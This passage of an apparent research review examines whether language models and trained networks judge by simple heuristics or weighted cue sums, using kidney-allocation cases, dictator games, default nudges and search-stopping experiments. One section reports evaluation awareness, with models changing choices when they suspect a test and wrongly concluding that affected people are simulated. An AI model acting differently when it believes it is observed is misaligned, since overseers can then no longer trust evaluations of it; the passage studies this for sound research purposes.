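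If a model simply adds, its rating of a person should follow from the sum of its ratings of that person's two acts. These sums explained 73% of the variation in how models rated people. That doesn't show that the models weighed both acts, because the sum would predict the ratings of a judge who ignores one act about as well. Suppose act ratings are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and the judge looks only at the more extreme of the two. The average square of the more extreme rating is 1/2 and that of the milder one is 1/6, so the sum would still explain (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6), or 75%, of the variation in this judge's ratings of people. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that any rule in which every act counts will fit such data well.

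The researchers therefore compared two groups of people whose acts had nearly equal sums. People in one group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong. The researchers' scale illustrates such acts with running into a burning building to save a stranger and punching a friend during an argument. People in the other group had two minor virtues, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside. The sums averaged 2119 and 2120, so a model that adds should have rated the groups alike. All ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. The gap remained in all ten when the researchers used human labels for how extreme each act was, and when they allowed for a curved relationship between the sums and the ratings.

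This extra weight on extreme acts means that the models are not simply adding the single-act ratings. A one-reason rule would also favor the extreme act, but by much more. A judge who went only by the more extreme act would prefer the rescuer every time, whereas a 35-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 55% of contests, so the minor wrong evidently counted against the rescuer. The models probably consider both acts and give the extreme one somewhat more weight than it has by itself. However, a model that judged some people by their best act and others by their worst could produce a similar average, so it would help to see the choices pair by pair.

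Two features of the design limit what the results show about heuristics. The instructions for comparing people with two acts told the models to "integrate all evidence", which is close to telling them not to use take-the-best. The result may therefore reflect how well models follow that instruction more than what they do without it. Also, because each person had exactly two acts, the average is always half the sum, so adding and averaging give the same ranking. Separating the two would require profiles with different numbers of acts, since adding a small kindness to a heroic rescue raises the total but lowers the average.

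Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the comparisons to 25 people. In five pairs, one profile had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. All ten models rated the same profile higher in each of these pairs, and people chose that profile in 62% of their answers. The models therefore agree with one another more than people do, at least on this question.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

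A weighted sum of cues gives each option a total that does not depend on the other options. Choices based on these totals must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent weighs cues by checking whether its choices are transitive, without knowing the weights or even the cues.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran this test on five models. They described seven kinds of wrong, such as physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, in one sentence each and asked which was morally worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They prepared six sets of these descriptions, each less severe than the last, and presented every pair in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply instead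 of sampling answers.

Since these are probabilities, "A beats B" needs a definition, and Wasson and colleagues tried three.

| Model of choice | What it requires | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | one ranking, followed with a probability of at least 50% on every pair | 36 |
| High certainty | one ranking, followed with a probability of at least 90% on every pair | 8 |
| General random utility | probabilities that could come from drawing a ranking at random from a fixed mixture | 13 |

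A ranking fit the choices in 36 sets, far more than expected by chance, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs (0.24%) amount to a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and six of those rankings were highly certain. But the fit was usually weak, and none of DeepSeek V3.2's nine rankings was highly certain.

The rankings were also unstable. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical cruelty from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second mildest. Position can also make choices look more consistent than they are. If an experimenter builds the pairs from a fixed list and always shows the earlier item first, a model that answers "1" every time will produce a perfect ranking regardless of the content.

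Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Stability to Inconsistency* that the number of options also matters. GPT-4o seldom chose an action based on sanctity when it had several options, but it fairly often agreed with such an action when that was the only one offered.

Averaging hides this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking. These four rankings were almost the same, with physical cruelty as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking differed from the ranking in every individual set.

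Averaging over presentation orders can hide cycles in a model's judgments. Suppose that in one order a model judges A worse than B with a probability of 80%, B worse than C with 80%, and A worse than C with only 30%. This is a cycle, because the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the other order the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 90%, which form a cycle in the opposite direction. All three averages are 60%, which gives the ranking A, B, C from worst to best, although neither order produces that ranking.

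The win rates in the kidney study are averages of this kind, taken over 30 runs and both positions. If a model always picks whoever is called Patient A, averaging over both positions produces an even split, which looks like indifference between the patients. To find out which rule a model used, researchers should therefore test the rule on each presentation separately and average only if the results agree.

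A first-word probability may not be a model's considered judgment. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off because they could not extract these probabilities after written reasoning. They note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they elaborate first, and they leave open whether deliberation would make the rankings more orderly.

### Cycles that a heuristic can produce

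Wasson and colleagues argue that if no ranking fits a model's choices, there are no grounds for saying that it weighs moral values. That seems right if weighing means comparing totals. The model could still be following a rule, though, because some heuristics produce choices that form cycles.

The threshold rule from earlier chooses the younger patient if the ages differ by at least 10 years and otherwise chooses the lighter drinker. We can apply it to a 40-year-old who has four drinks a day, a 47-year-old who has two and a 54-year-old who has none.

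- The 40-year-old and the 47-year-old are seven years apart, so drinking decides and the 47-year-old gets the kidney.
- The 47-year-old and the 54-year-old are also seven years apart, so the 54-year-old gets it.
- The 40-year-old and the 54-year-old are 14 years apart, so age decides and the 40-year-old gets it.

Each patient wins one comparison and loses the other. The same rule produces all three choices, and each is easy to defend, but no ranking of the patients fits them all. Strict take-the-best, which acts on any difference in age, would rank the patients from youngest to oldest.

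Tallying can also produce circular preferences when the cues are graded. Jagadish and colleagues use a version in which an option gets one point for each cue on which it is better, however small the difference. Suppose a 30-year-old has two drinks a day and has waited one year for a kidney, a 40-year-old has four drinks a day and has waited five years, and a 50-year-old does not drink and has waited three years. The 30-year-old beats the 40-year-old on age and drinking, the 40-year-old beats the 50-year-old on age and waiting time, and the 50-year-old beats the 30-year-old on drinking and waiting time.

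A cycle is therefore evidence against a weighted sum but is consistent with several heuristics. This is an inference from how the rules work, and Wasson and colleagues did not test it. It is plausible that people use thresholds, since some interviewees said they ignored small differences between patients when asked about kidney allocation.

To test whether a model uses a threshold, an experimenter would need cues with known values. The experimenter could then use the rule to predict which patients should form a cycle, and the cycle should remain when their positions are swapped. If the three patients were 40, 44 and 48 instead, every age gap would be below the threshold, so the model should choose the lighter drinker in each pair and the cycle should disappear. Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, which have no cue values to adjust. Many of their results also changed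 when the order was reversed, so position is more likely than a threshold to have caused many of their cycles.

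## Experiments that change the environment

Ecological rationality predicts that a decision maker will use different rules in different environments. To test this on AI agents, researchers can train a network from scratch in an environment they design, which lets them control what it learns. They can also change the situation they describe to an already trained language model.

### A network that learns to compare options

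In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained networks from scratch on tasks of ten choices each. In each choice, two options differed on four numerical cues, and the network had to predict which one scored higher on a hidden measure. Each cue had a positive or negative weight that changed only between tasks. The option with the higher weighted sum of cues usually scored higher, but the scores were noisy enough that an ideal statistician would be wrong 15% of the time on the tenth choice.

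The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its activations forward to the next step as memory. It handles each choice in three steps.

1. It takes in the previous pair of options and the correct answer, and updates its memory.
2. It uses the memory to estimate the four weights.
3. It multiplies these estimates by the differences between the two new options and converts the total into a probability that the first option is better.

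The network's connections start out random, so its first estimates are useless. Training on many tasks adjusts the connections to improve its predictions. After that the connections stay fixed, and the network learns the weights of each new task using only its memory. This is called meta-learning because training produces a learning method that researchers would otherwise have to write by hand.

Binz and colleagues also made complexity costly. Their training minimizes

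prediction error + β × description length,

where the description length is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the network's connections. If β is zero, complexity costs nothing. If it is higher, training removes connections that do not improve the predictions enough to justify their cost.

The researchers set up three environments. In the first, the cues always arrived in order of importance, but the network had to learn whether a high value was good or bad. In the second, a high value was always good, but the network had to learn the order of importance. In the third, it had to learn both.

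To see which rule a network had learned, the researchers calculated the Gini coefficient of its estimated weights, a measure economists use for income inequality. Four equal weights give 0, and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25. If one cue has all the weight, the coefficient is 0.75, the maximum for four cues.

With the complexity penalty, the network given the ranking had coefficients close to the maximum, so it based its decisions on one cue. The network given the directions had coefficients close to 0, so it weighted all cues equally, much like tallying. The network given neither had coefficients across the whole range, so it used weighted combinations of cues. A likely explanation for the first two results is that a fixed order lets a network connect the first cue to the answer and ignore the other three, while known directions let it add up the cues with almost nothing left to learn.

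Without the penalty, the networks in the first two environments tended toward the heuristics only early on, then moved to more complex weightings as they received feedback. Producing a heuristic therefore required both the environment and a limit on complexity. Experiments on people could not have shown this, because a person's mental limits cannot be switched off. Large language models have far more capacity than such small tasks need, so this result gives little reason to expect them to rely on one cue.

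Students who did the same tasks, presented as a sports competition between aliens, behaved much like the networks. The researchers told one group the ranking of the cues, and a one-cue rule best described 23 of those 28 students. They told another group the directions of the cues, and equal weighting best described all 24. A third group got neither, and the penalized network best described 22 of 27. The third group had only two cues, because many students had done little better than chance with four.

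These results support ecological rationality with two qualifications. First, the true weights had the same spread in all three environments, and only the learner's information about them changed. Todd and Gigerenzer tie take-the-best to environments where a few cues dominate, so testing their claim would require varying the spread. Second, each environment had its own network. The experiment therefore shows that different histories produce different rules, but it doesn't test whether one agent would switch rules when its environment changes.

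### A heuristic that stays in the background

One agent can contain more than one rule. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two recurrent networks that receive the same input. A default network learns a simple version of the agent's usual behavior, and a control network has the final say over what the agent does. Training maximizes

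reward − λ × (description length of the default policy + deviation of the control policy from it),

where a policy is a mapping from situations to actions and λ sets how much the two penalties count. The agent therefore does best if a simple default handles most situations and the control network overrides it only when that pays.

In a navigation task, a signal indicated which of two goals the agent should go to, and it indicated one goal more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the signal. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal.

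After training on Binz's task with ranked cues, the agent based its decisions on one cue. With a smaller penalty for deviating from the default, the agent weighed several cues, but its default network still favored one. The two networks disagreed more on choices where the agent departed from the heuristic.

Someone who saw only this second agent's choices would correctly conclude that it weighs cues, but would miss that it had also learned a heuristic. The stakes could affect how much an agent relies on each. Doubling every reward in the formula has the same effect as halving λ, so an agent trained with higher stakes should rely less on its simple default. Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the penalty directly and did not test the effect of changing the stakes.

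### Tasks written by a language model

Binz and colleagues drew their weights from a bell curve, but real environments may be quite different. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to generate the tasks. The model first generated realistic cues and something they predict, such as calorie intake to predict body weight, and then generated numbers for them. For choices between two options, the researchers generated about 7,000 tasks for each of Binz's three conditions. They trained a separate network on each set without a complexity penalty and tested the networks on Binz's original tasks.

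| Training tasks | Average Gini coefficient | Rule, according to Jagadish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cues ranked by importance | 0.34 | one-reason decision |
| All cues positive | 0.07 | equal weighting |
| Neither specified | 0.18 | weighted combination |

Ecological rationality predicts this order of the three coefficients, but the label "one-reason" is doubtful. A coefficient of 0.34 is far below the maximum of 0.75. Weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.33, even though the three lesser cues together count as much as the first. The true weights in Binz's tasks have an average coefficient of about 0.3, so a learner that used all four cues in the right proportions would get nearly the same result. The average could also come from a mixture of tasks in which the network used one cue and tasks in which it weighted all four equally.

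There is a mathematical reason to expect such in-between results. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of statistical learning, in which the learner's initial assumptions are infinitely strong. Ordinary regression, whose weights are based only on the data, is the opposite extreme, and learners in between performed better than either. Training that rewards only accuracy should therefore often produce a learner that is partly heuristic, and there may be no clear answer to which of three rules it uses.

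Jagadish and colleagues also tested whether their network described human choices better than one-cue and equal-weight rules. They estimated that the network best described 73% of people in a two-cue experiment and 63% in a four-cue experiment. But these people had received neither the ranking nor the directions, and Binz's theory predicts that neither heuristic will do well in that condition. The groups that did have such information would have been a harder test for the network.

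### From alien sports to social dilemmas

None of these tasks involves a moral judgment. Predicting which alien will win has a right answer, and the network learns from that answer. If a language model wrote kidney cases instead, it would also have to supply the right answers, and the trained network would learn that model's moral opinions.

Social dilemmas avoid this problem because the rules of the game determine the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. An experimenter could train some agents in a world where partners meet once and others in a world where they meet 50 times, and vary the complexity penalty in each. Tit-for-tat, one of Gigerenzer's four rules, needs repeated meetings to work, so it should appear only in the second world.

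With a partner who always cooperates, an agent behaves the same whether it uses tit-for-tat, cooperates unconditionally, or never forgives a betrayal. Counting how often it cooperates would therefore not identify its rule. To separate the rules, the experimenter could have the partner cheat once, in round 3.

| Rule | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates | cooperates |
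| Tit-for-tat | cheats | cooperates |
| Never forgive | cheats | cheats |

Even then, an agent rewarded only for its own winnings might cooperate purely because cooperating increases them. Whether that counts as moral behavior depends on the theory. It could count under Gigerenzer's account, since none of his four rules is specifically moral.

### Language models in the dictator game

Trained language models can play such games without further training. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and alone decides how much to give to another player. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but people give away about 28% on average.

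Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the game on eight language models, most of them small and all well behind today's. They varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message). To make the results less dependent on one phrasing, they wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each one ten times. Each model answered in its own words and then converted its answers into numbers, so some of the variation may come from misread answers.

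Most models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5, which was more often selfish. The changes hardly affected Claude 3 Haiku, but all three affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency.

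Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" mostly had little effect. Einwiller and colleagues also tried the long instructions that companies had written for their own chatbots. The instructions for DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini clearly more generous, while those for Claude had little effect on any model.

The theory of ecological rationality concerns changes to the structure of a situation, such as who gains how much. Replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC" doesn't change that structure, so its effect is a baseline for how much wording alone matters. This effect is so large for Gemini that Gemini's response to larger amounts is hard to interpret. The amounts are also only words to a language model, because it doesn't gain what it keeps or lose what it gives. In Moskovitz's agent, by contrast, the rewards determined what the networks learned.

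In a dictator game with one recipient, an equal split could come from another of Gigerenzer's rules, dividing a resource equally, or from several other rules, including a form of weighing. Two changes to the game would distinguish these rules: tripling every dollar given before it reaches the recipient, and having three recipients instead of one. The table shows how much a dictator with $12 would keep under each rule.

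| Rule | Standard game | Gifts tripled | Three recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the $12 equally | $6 | $6 | $3 |
| Keep half | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Make everyone's final amount equal | $6 | $9 | $3 |
| Weigh everyone's gains, with each extra dollar worth less | $6 | $3 | $3 |

The weigher in the last row maximizes the sum of the square roots of the final amounts. When gifts triple, this player gives more, $9, because each dollar given adds $3 to the recipient's amount, which comes to $27. All four rules lead to the same gift in the standard game, the only version Einwiller and colleagues used, so their results cannot show which rule the models followed. Researchers can also change how much a model gives by altering its activations, but the two changes in the table require only a new prompt.

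### What the experimenter does not control

Experimenters who train a network from scratch can specify its environment exactly, but with a finished language model they can specify only the text it receives during the experiment. The model's behavior also depends on its training text and on the feedback its developer used to shape its answers, and outside researchers seldom have access to either. Jagadish and colleagues give this as a reason for training their own networks. They argue that even if a language model matched human behavior well, its training data would be too vast and opaque for researchers to tell why.

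Ecological rationality is the idea that a rule fits the environment it developed in. A language model did not develop its rule in the dictator game, which is a serious problem for using the game to test this idea. If human raters preferred fair answers during training, an equal split may be well adapted to winning their approval, and the payoffs in the game may hardly matter. Einwiller and colleagues mention this kind of explanation and the possibility that models have no self-interest to begin with, and say that the explanations are hard to isolate.

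The models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the test itself. Economists have published dictator-game experiments since the 1990s, and textbooks discuss what a fair player would do. A model that recognizes the game can give the textbook answer without applying any rule to the payoffs. Most of the models gave more than the 28% typical of people, so they were at least not reproducing the average human result.

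The kidney survey raises the same concern, because it had been public for several years when Dickerson and colleagues gave it to language models. A model that repeated the survey's result would have preferred Patient B, the old light drinker in good health. DeepSeek-R1 apparently chose Patient A most of the time, so memory of the survey does not explain its choices. The model could still have learned general arguments about age from articles on organ allocation.

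### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being evaluated. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this recognition has become more common as models have become more capable. A short vignette about two patients and one kidney is easy to recognize as a test.

A model can recognize a test without changing its choice. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for cases where recognition did change the choice. cheema reports that this audit connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The direction and size of the change in behavior are what matter for an experiment on heuristics, but cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about either.

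If test awareness increases a model's giving by the same amount in every condition, comparisons between conditions remain valid. For example, if it adds $1 to every gift, a model that would have given $6 in one game and $9 in another gives $7 and $10, and the difference is still $3. Comparisons can be misleading when one condition raises test awareness more than the other. An experimenter who wants to know whether being watched affects giving might tell the model that nobody will ever see its decision. That sentence is a strong hint of a test, so the "unobserved" condition could be the one in which the model acts most as if someone were watching.

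Making the scenario more realistic may help, but a model's judgment about what is real is not always reliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that people affected by its actions were simulated. So researchers cannot assume that removing the obvious signs of a test removes the model's belief that it is being tested. A better check is to run the experiment in both a plainly artificial version and a realistic one, and see whether changing the payoffs has the same effect in both.

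### New scenarios, disguised cues and designed histories

The easiest way to address familiarity is to write new scenarios. Replacing dollars with liters of water or kilograms of rice, as Einwiller and colleagues did, changes very little, because one player still divides something with another. It would be better to put the same payoffs into a different story, such as one about a clinic manager who assigns nursing hours to two wards. The model may still recognize the structure, and the new story brings in its own associations, for instance about what managers owe their staff. Testing several stories with the same payoffs would show whether the model's choices depend on the story. Once published, the stories can end up in the training text of later models.

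A more radical remedy is to disguise the cues. Binz and colleagues used aliens so that students could not rely on earlier opinions about the numbers. An experimenter could similarly describe two patients only by "attribute 1" and "attribute 2" and say which attribute matters more. This tests how a model combines cues it has no prior associations with. But it also removes what made the choice moral, and a model that uses take-the-best for unnamed attributes may still weigh age against drinking when the attributes are named. Invented words do not solve the problem, because the experimenter has to explain that a patient's "zorn" is the time spent waiting, which brings back whatever the model learned about waiting lists in training.

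The third remedy is for the experimenter to set the training history too. The experimenter could train two copies of the same model further on different sets of moral cases, then test both on identical cases. If their choices differed reliably across several training runs, the added training would have to be the cause. Both copies would still retain what the original model had learned. Training from scratch would avoid this, but the small networks that researchers can easily train from scratch cannot read a description of two patients.

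Even when experimenters fully control a learner's history, that history may not determine which rule it learns. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* makes this point about an experiment in which people learned to judge how poisonous insects were. Take-the-best and a weighted strategy always agreed in the training examples, so it was natural for people to settle on one useful cue, which they had never seen conflict with the others.

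The kidney pairs could easily produce the same situation. Age-first take-the-best and a weighted sum with weights of 4, 3 and 2 give different answers only for the pair of Patient A and Patient B. Training a model on the other 27 pairs would not teach it which of the two rules to use, so its choice between A and B would depend on how it generalizes. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, note that they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the best possible learner, so the experimenter cannot predict the choice from the training set alone. Adding the missing pair would teach the model which patient to choose, but the model could learn that answer as an exception without changing the rule it uses elsewhere.

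## What agents look up and when they stop

Researchers can observe how an AI agent searches for information by giving it a task like Mouselab, in which it has to request each fact. They can then compare the log of its requests with the search and stopping rules that a heuristic specifies. A written kidney case doesn't allow this comparison because it gives the agent all the facts at once.

### A grid of hidden values

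In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models their own text version of a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each containing 0 to 10 of each prize. The player knows what each prize is worth but loses 2 points each time they check how many of one prize a basket contains. In one game, the five prizes were worth 17, 8, 3, 1 and 1 points. A basket's value is therefore a weighted sum with known weights. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

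People earned about 161 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without opening a cell and earned 147. GPT-4o Mini opened so many cells that it earned only 143. It tended to open them in multiples of five, which suggests it was opening whole rows or columns. The other models searched more like people.

Opening cells by row suggests a different decision rule from opening them by column. In a grid with five prizes and five baskets, a row shows how many of one prize each basket contains, and a column shows everything in one basket. Someone who opens only the row for the 17-point prize and picks the basket with the largest number is deciding on one cue, as in take-the-best. Someone who opens column after column is collecting the information needed to calculate a weighted sum. Five opened cells could be a full row or a full column, so the number of cells opened is not enough to identify the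 rule.

These models belong to an earlier generation. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), the later version of the study, covered fourteen models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*). It still found that models sometimes paid too much for information and sometimes ignored what was available. Some models opened only cells on the far left of the grid or along a diagonal, which neither take-the-best nor weighing would predict. Cherep told Dolan that the models often differed more in their strategies than in their results.

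### When one option is the default

In one part of the 2025 study, half of the games began by offering the player a default basket, which the player could accept or decline and play on. People ended up with that basket in 88% of these games, compared with 51% when nothing marked it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time.

The models' acceptance of defaults looks like Gigerenzer's default rule. The game is better evidence of the process than a donor register because it also records what players look up before choosing. With the default on offer, four models had identical average earnings of 179.54 points, as expected if they accepted every default and never spent points on opening a cell. People earned 175, so following the default was a good strategy here. Cherep and colleagues had made the default the basket with the most prizes in total, so a player who accepted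 it without opening any cells would make the same choice as one who opened every cell and weighted all prizes equally.

Gemini 1.5 Pro took the default basket about as often as people did, but in a different way. Unless the prompt included examples of human play, it always declined the basket when it was offered, then often chose it later.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reversing a default also reverses the choice, using newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They built an online grocery store where 3,600 agents shopped through a web browser, choosing between two products in each of six categories. Among agents that saw a default, half found one product preselected and half found the other, so agents that ignored the default would keep it 50% of the time. With reasoning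 switched off, agents kept it 92% of the time, whichever product it was.

With high reasoning effort the figure was 86%, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it fell from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any visible effect. When a label said that a product had the highest customer satisfaction, the share of choices going to that product rose slightly, from 96% without reasoning to 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues compare this to human deliberation, in which people can override automatic responses but also give more consideration to what others think. A simpler explanation is that customer satisfaction is some evidence of quality, whereas preselection is hardly a reason to buy anything. Keeping the default also had no downside for the agents, because the user had not stated any preferences.

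Defaults matter more when a choice affects other people. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in a game in which four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and taking too much ruins it for everyone. The prompt filled in a number in advance, in some cases 26, which no standard strategy recommends. Qwen3.5-9B kept 26 with a probability of 27% when the prompt said "you can change it if you want", 90% when it said "you may keep it or choose another", and 0% when it said "select whatever number you prefer".

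This is hard to describe as a fixed rule of leaving defaults alone. Under the same wording, Llama 3.3 kept a default of 18 with 99% probability but a default of 26 with only 1%, so the number itself evidently mattered. One of Johnson and Goldstein's explanations is that people take a default as a recommendation. That fits the weak effect of the most permissive wording, but it fits less well with a second game, about contributing to a common good, in which "The system suggests" had less effect than the neutral wording.

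### Stopping on the evidence or on the clock

An agent might stop searching because the last fact settled the question, because it has already made a certain number of requests, or because it is about to run out of them. Take-the-best requires the agent to stop for the first reason. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between the three reasons in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*.

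Their agents answered factual questions by searching a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts they needed. Each agent had eight actions, including the one used to answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs they replaced every result, in others only the first one, two or three, and in others everything from the third result on. Giving up early was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others.

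After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy, so the agent in the experiment never saw the question. Nobody can do this with people, because asking someone for a judgment may change what they do next.

The agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them rarely acted on that judgment. After five such judgments in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on 1 of 292 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. Haiku could have answered many of these questions without searching further, since it got 114 of the 284 right from memory when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

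If a source fails from the start, an agent that has seen more useless results has also been searching for longer. Comparing how often it answers after four or five useless results with how often it answers after one or two therefore can't show whether the evidence or the length of the search made it stop. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to respond to the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has received four results. In one history it judged all four useless, and in another it judged only the second useful. Δ is the probability that the agent answers in the first history minus the probability that it answers in the second. If the clock or the deadline determines when the agent stops, Δ is zero, because both histories are equally long. If a long run of useless results makes it stop, Δ is positive.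 If Δ is negative, the agent answers more often after finding something useful, which can be sensible.

They checked both comparisons on simulated agents whose rules they knew.

| Simulated agent | Late minus early | Same step (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at the deadline | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers at its sixth action | +0.50 | 0 |
| Stops after five useless results in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Stops after seven useless results in a row | 0 | 0 |

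The last row shows a limit of the method. With eight actions, the seventh useless result comes just before the deadline, so a rule of stopping after seven useless results looks the same as having no stopping rule.

For the four open-weight models without help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. When software removed the search tool after five useless judgments in a row, Δ rose to between +0.33 and +0.37. Telling the models the same rule had much less effect, because only two of the four followed it, and only partly. An experimenter who tells an agent to use take-the-best therefore still has to check that it does.

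A second test changed the action limit. When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions and counted down, the three smallest models mostly answered on the last action. When the limit was sixteen, they typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth if the source was failing. They made about twice as many searches and were no more successful. With the software rule, they answered at the same point under both limits.

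Success rates would not have revealed this difference. Qwen3-8B was right on 46% of questions with the countdown and 47% with the software rule, although it stopped at the deadline in one case and on the evidence in the other. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent spent 134 points inspecting all 14 candidates, while a version with further training stopped after eight, having spent 27 points, and picked the same candidate.

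Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. But it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the software rule would have stopped it. Most of the other models were small. The strongest current models were not tested and may well do better.

### Letting an agent ask about patients

The basket game and the search experiment have correct answers, so it is possible to tell when an agent has looked up too much, but neither is about moral choices. There is little comparable work on morality. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) notes that few studies assess whether models recognize that they need more information before making an ethical judgment. *Who Gets the Kidney?* let models express indecision, which they seldom did. In one version they could do so by answering "I need more information", but they would not have received any.

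A moral search task could use the same kidney cases. The agent has one kidney to give and two patients, whose ages, drinking and general health are hidden. Each request reveals one of these six facts, and the agent may decide at any time.

Someone who uses take-the-best and ranks age first asks for both ages, and looks up another fact only if the ages are the same. Someone who uses a weighted sum may read every fact, or may save effort by stopping once the facts still hidden can't change the choice. The table shows what each would do with Patient A (the young heavy drinker with past cancer) and Patient B (the old light drinker in good health), and with a second pair in which the younger patient is also the lighter drinker.

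| Rule | Patient A and Patient B | Young light drinker and old heavy drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, age first | 2 facts, chooses A | 2 facts, chooses the younger |
| Weights 4, 3, 2, reading everything | 6 facts, chooses B | 6 facts, chooses the younger |
| Weights 4, 3, 2, stopping early | 6 facts, chooses B | 3 facts, chooses the younger |
| Weights 4, 2, 1, stopping early | 2 facts, chooses A | 2 facts, chooses the younger |

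In the second pair, every rule gives the kidney to the same patient, but the searches differ. With weights of 4 for age, 3 for drinking and 2 for health, the younger patient leads by 4 once the ages are known, but drinking and health together could still count 5 against them. The third fact shows that this patient drinks little, so only health could still count against them. Health is worth only 2, so the search can end there. This weighted rule and age-first take-the-best choose different patients only when comparing Patient A with Patient B, but they request different numbers of facts in all 16 pairs with different ages.

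The last row is a harder case because an agent with weights of 4, 2 and 1 that stops early makes the same two requests as a take-the-best user. One way to separate them is to use exact ages and numbers of drinks, and tell the agent how much the hidden cue could matter. Suppose age and drinking are the only facts, and a weigher again counts a year of age as 1 point and a daily drink as 3. If the prompt sets a maximum of four drinks a day, drinking can make up at most 12 points, so the weigher can skip it when the age gap is more than 12 years. If the maximum is eight drinks, the gap must be more than 24 years. The maximum doesn't affect a strict take-the-best user, who skips drinking whenever the ages differ, or an agent that ignores age gaps under 10 years, which skips it whenever the gap is at least 10.

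The order in which an agent requests facts is weaker evidence. Take-the-best compares patients one fact at a time, so an agent that reads all of Patient A's file before opening Patient B's is not following it. But an agent that weighs the facts can also compare patients this way. The experimenter should also shuffle the menu of facts, since an agent that always asks about age first may be doing so only because age is listed first.

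Both of Zhang and colleagues' tests can be used with AI agents. After four requests, an agent might know the ages and drinking habits of two patients who are the same age. An agent using take-the-best would stop if their drinking differs and look up their health if it doesn't. An agent that decides when to stop only by how many requests it has made would stop equally often in both cases. To test for a deadline effect, the experimenter could offer twelve facts and allow six requests in some runs and twelve in others.

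An agent that asks for more facts may not be weighing them. It might settle on the younger patient after two requests and keep asking without using the answers. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a substantial share of the tests that models paid for could not have changed their decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) suggests checking for this by including irrelevant "twins", which are facts of the same kind about something else. In the kidney task, one twin could be the age of a patient who is not eligible for this kidney. An agent that requests it is probably requesting facts without regard to their relevance. The same benchmark includes a condition in which the agent receives all the information at the start. Adding that condition to the kidney task would show whether having to search changes whom the agent chooses.

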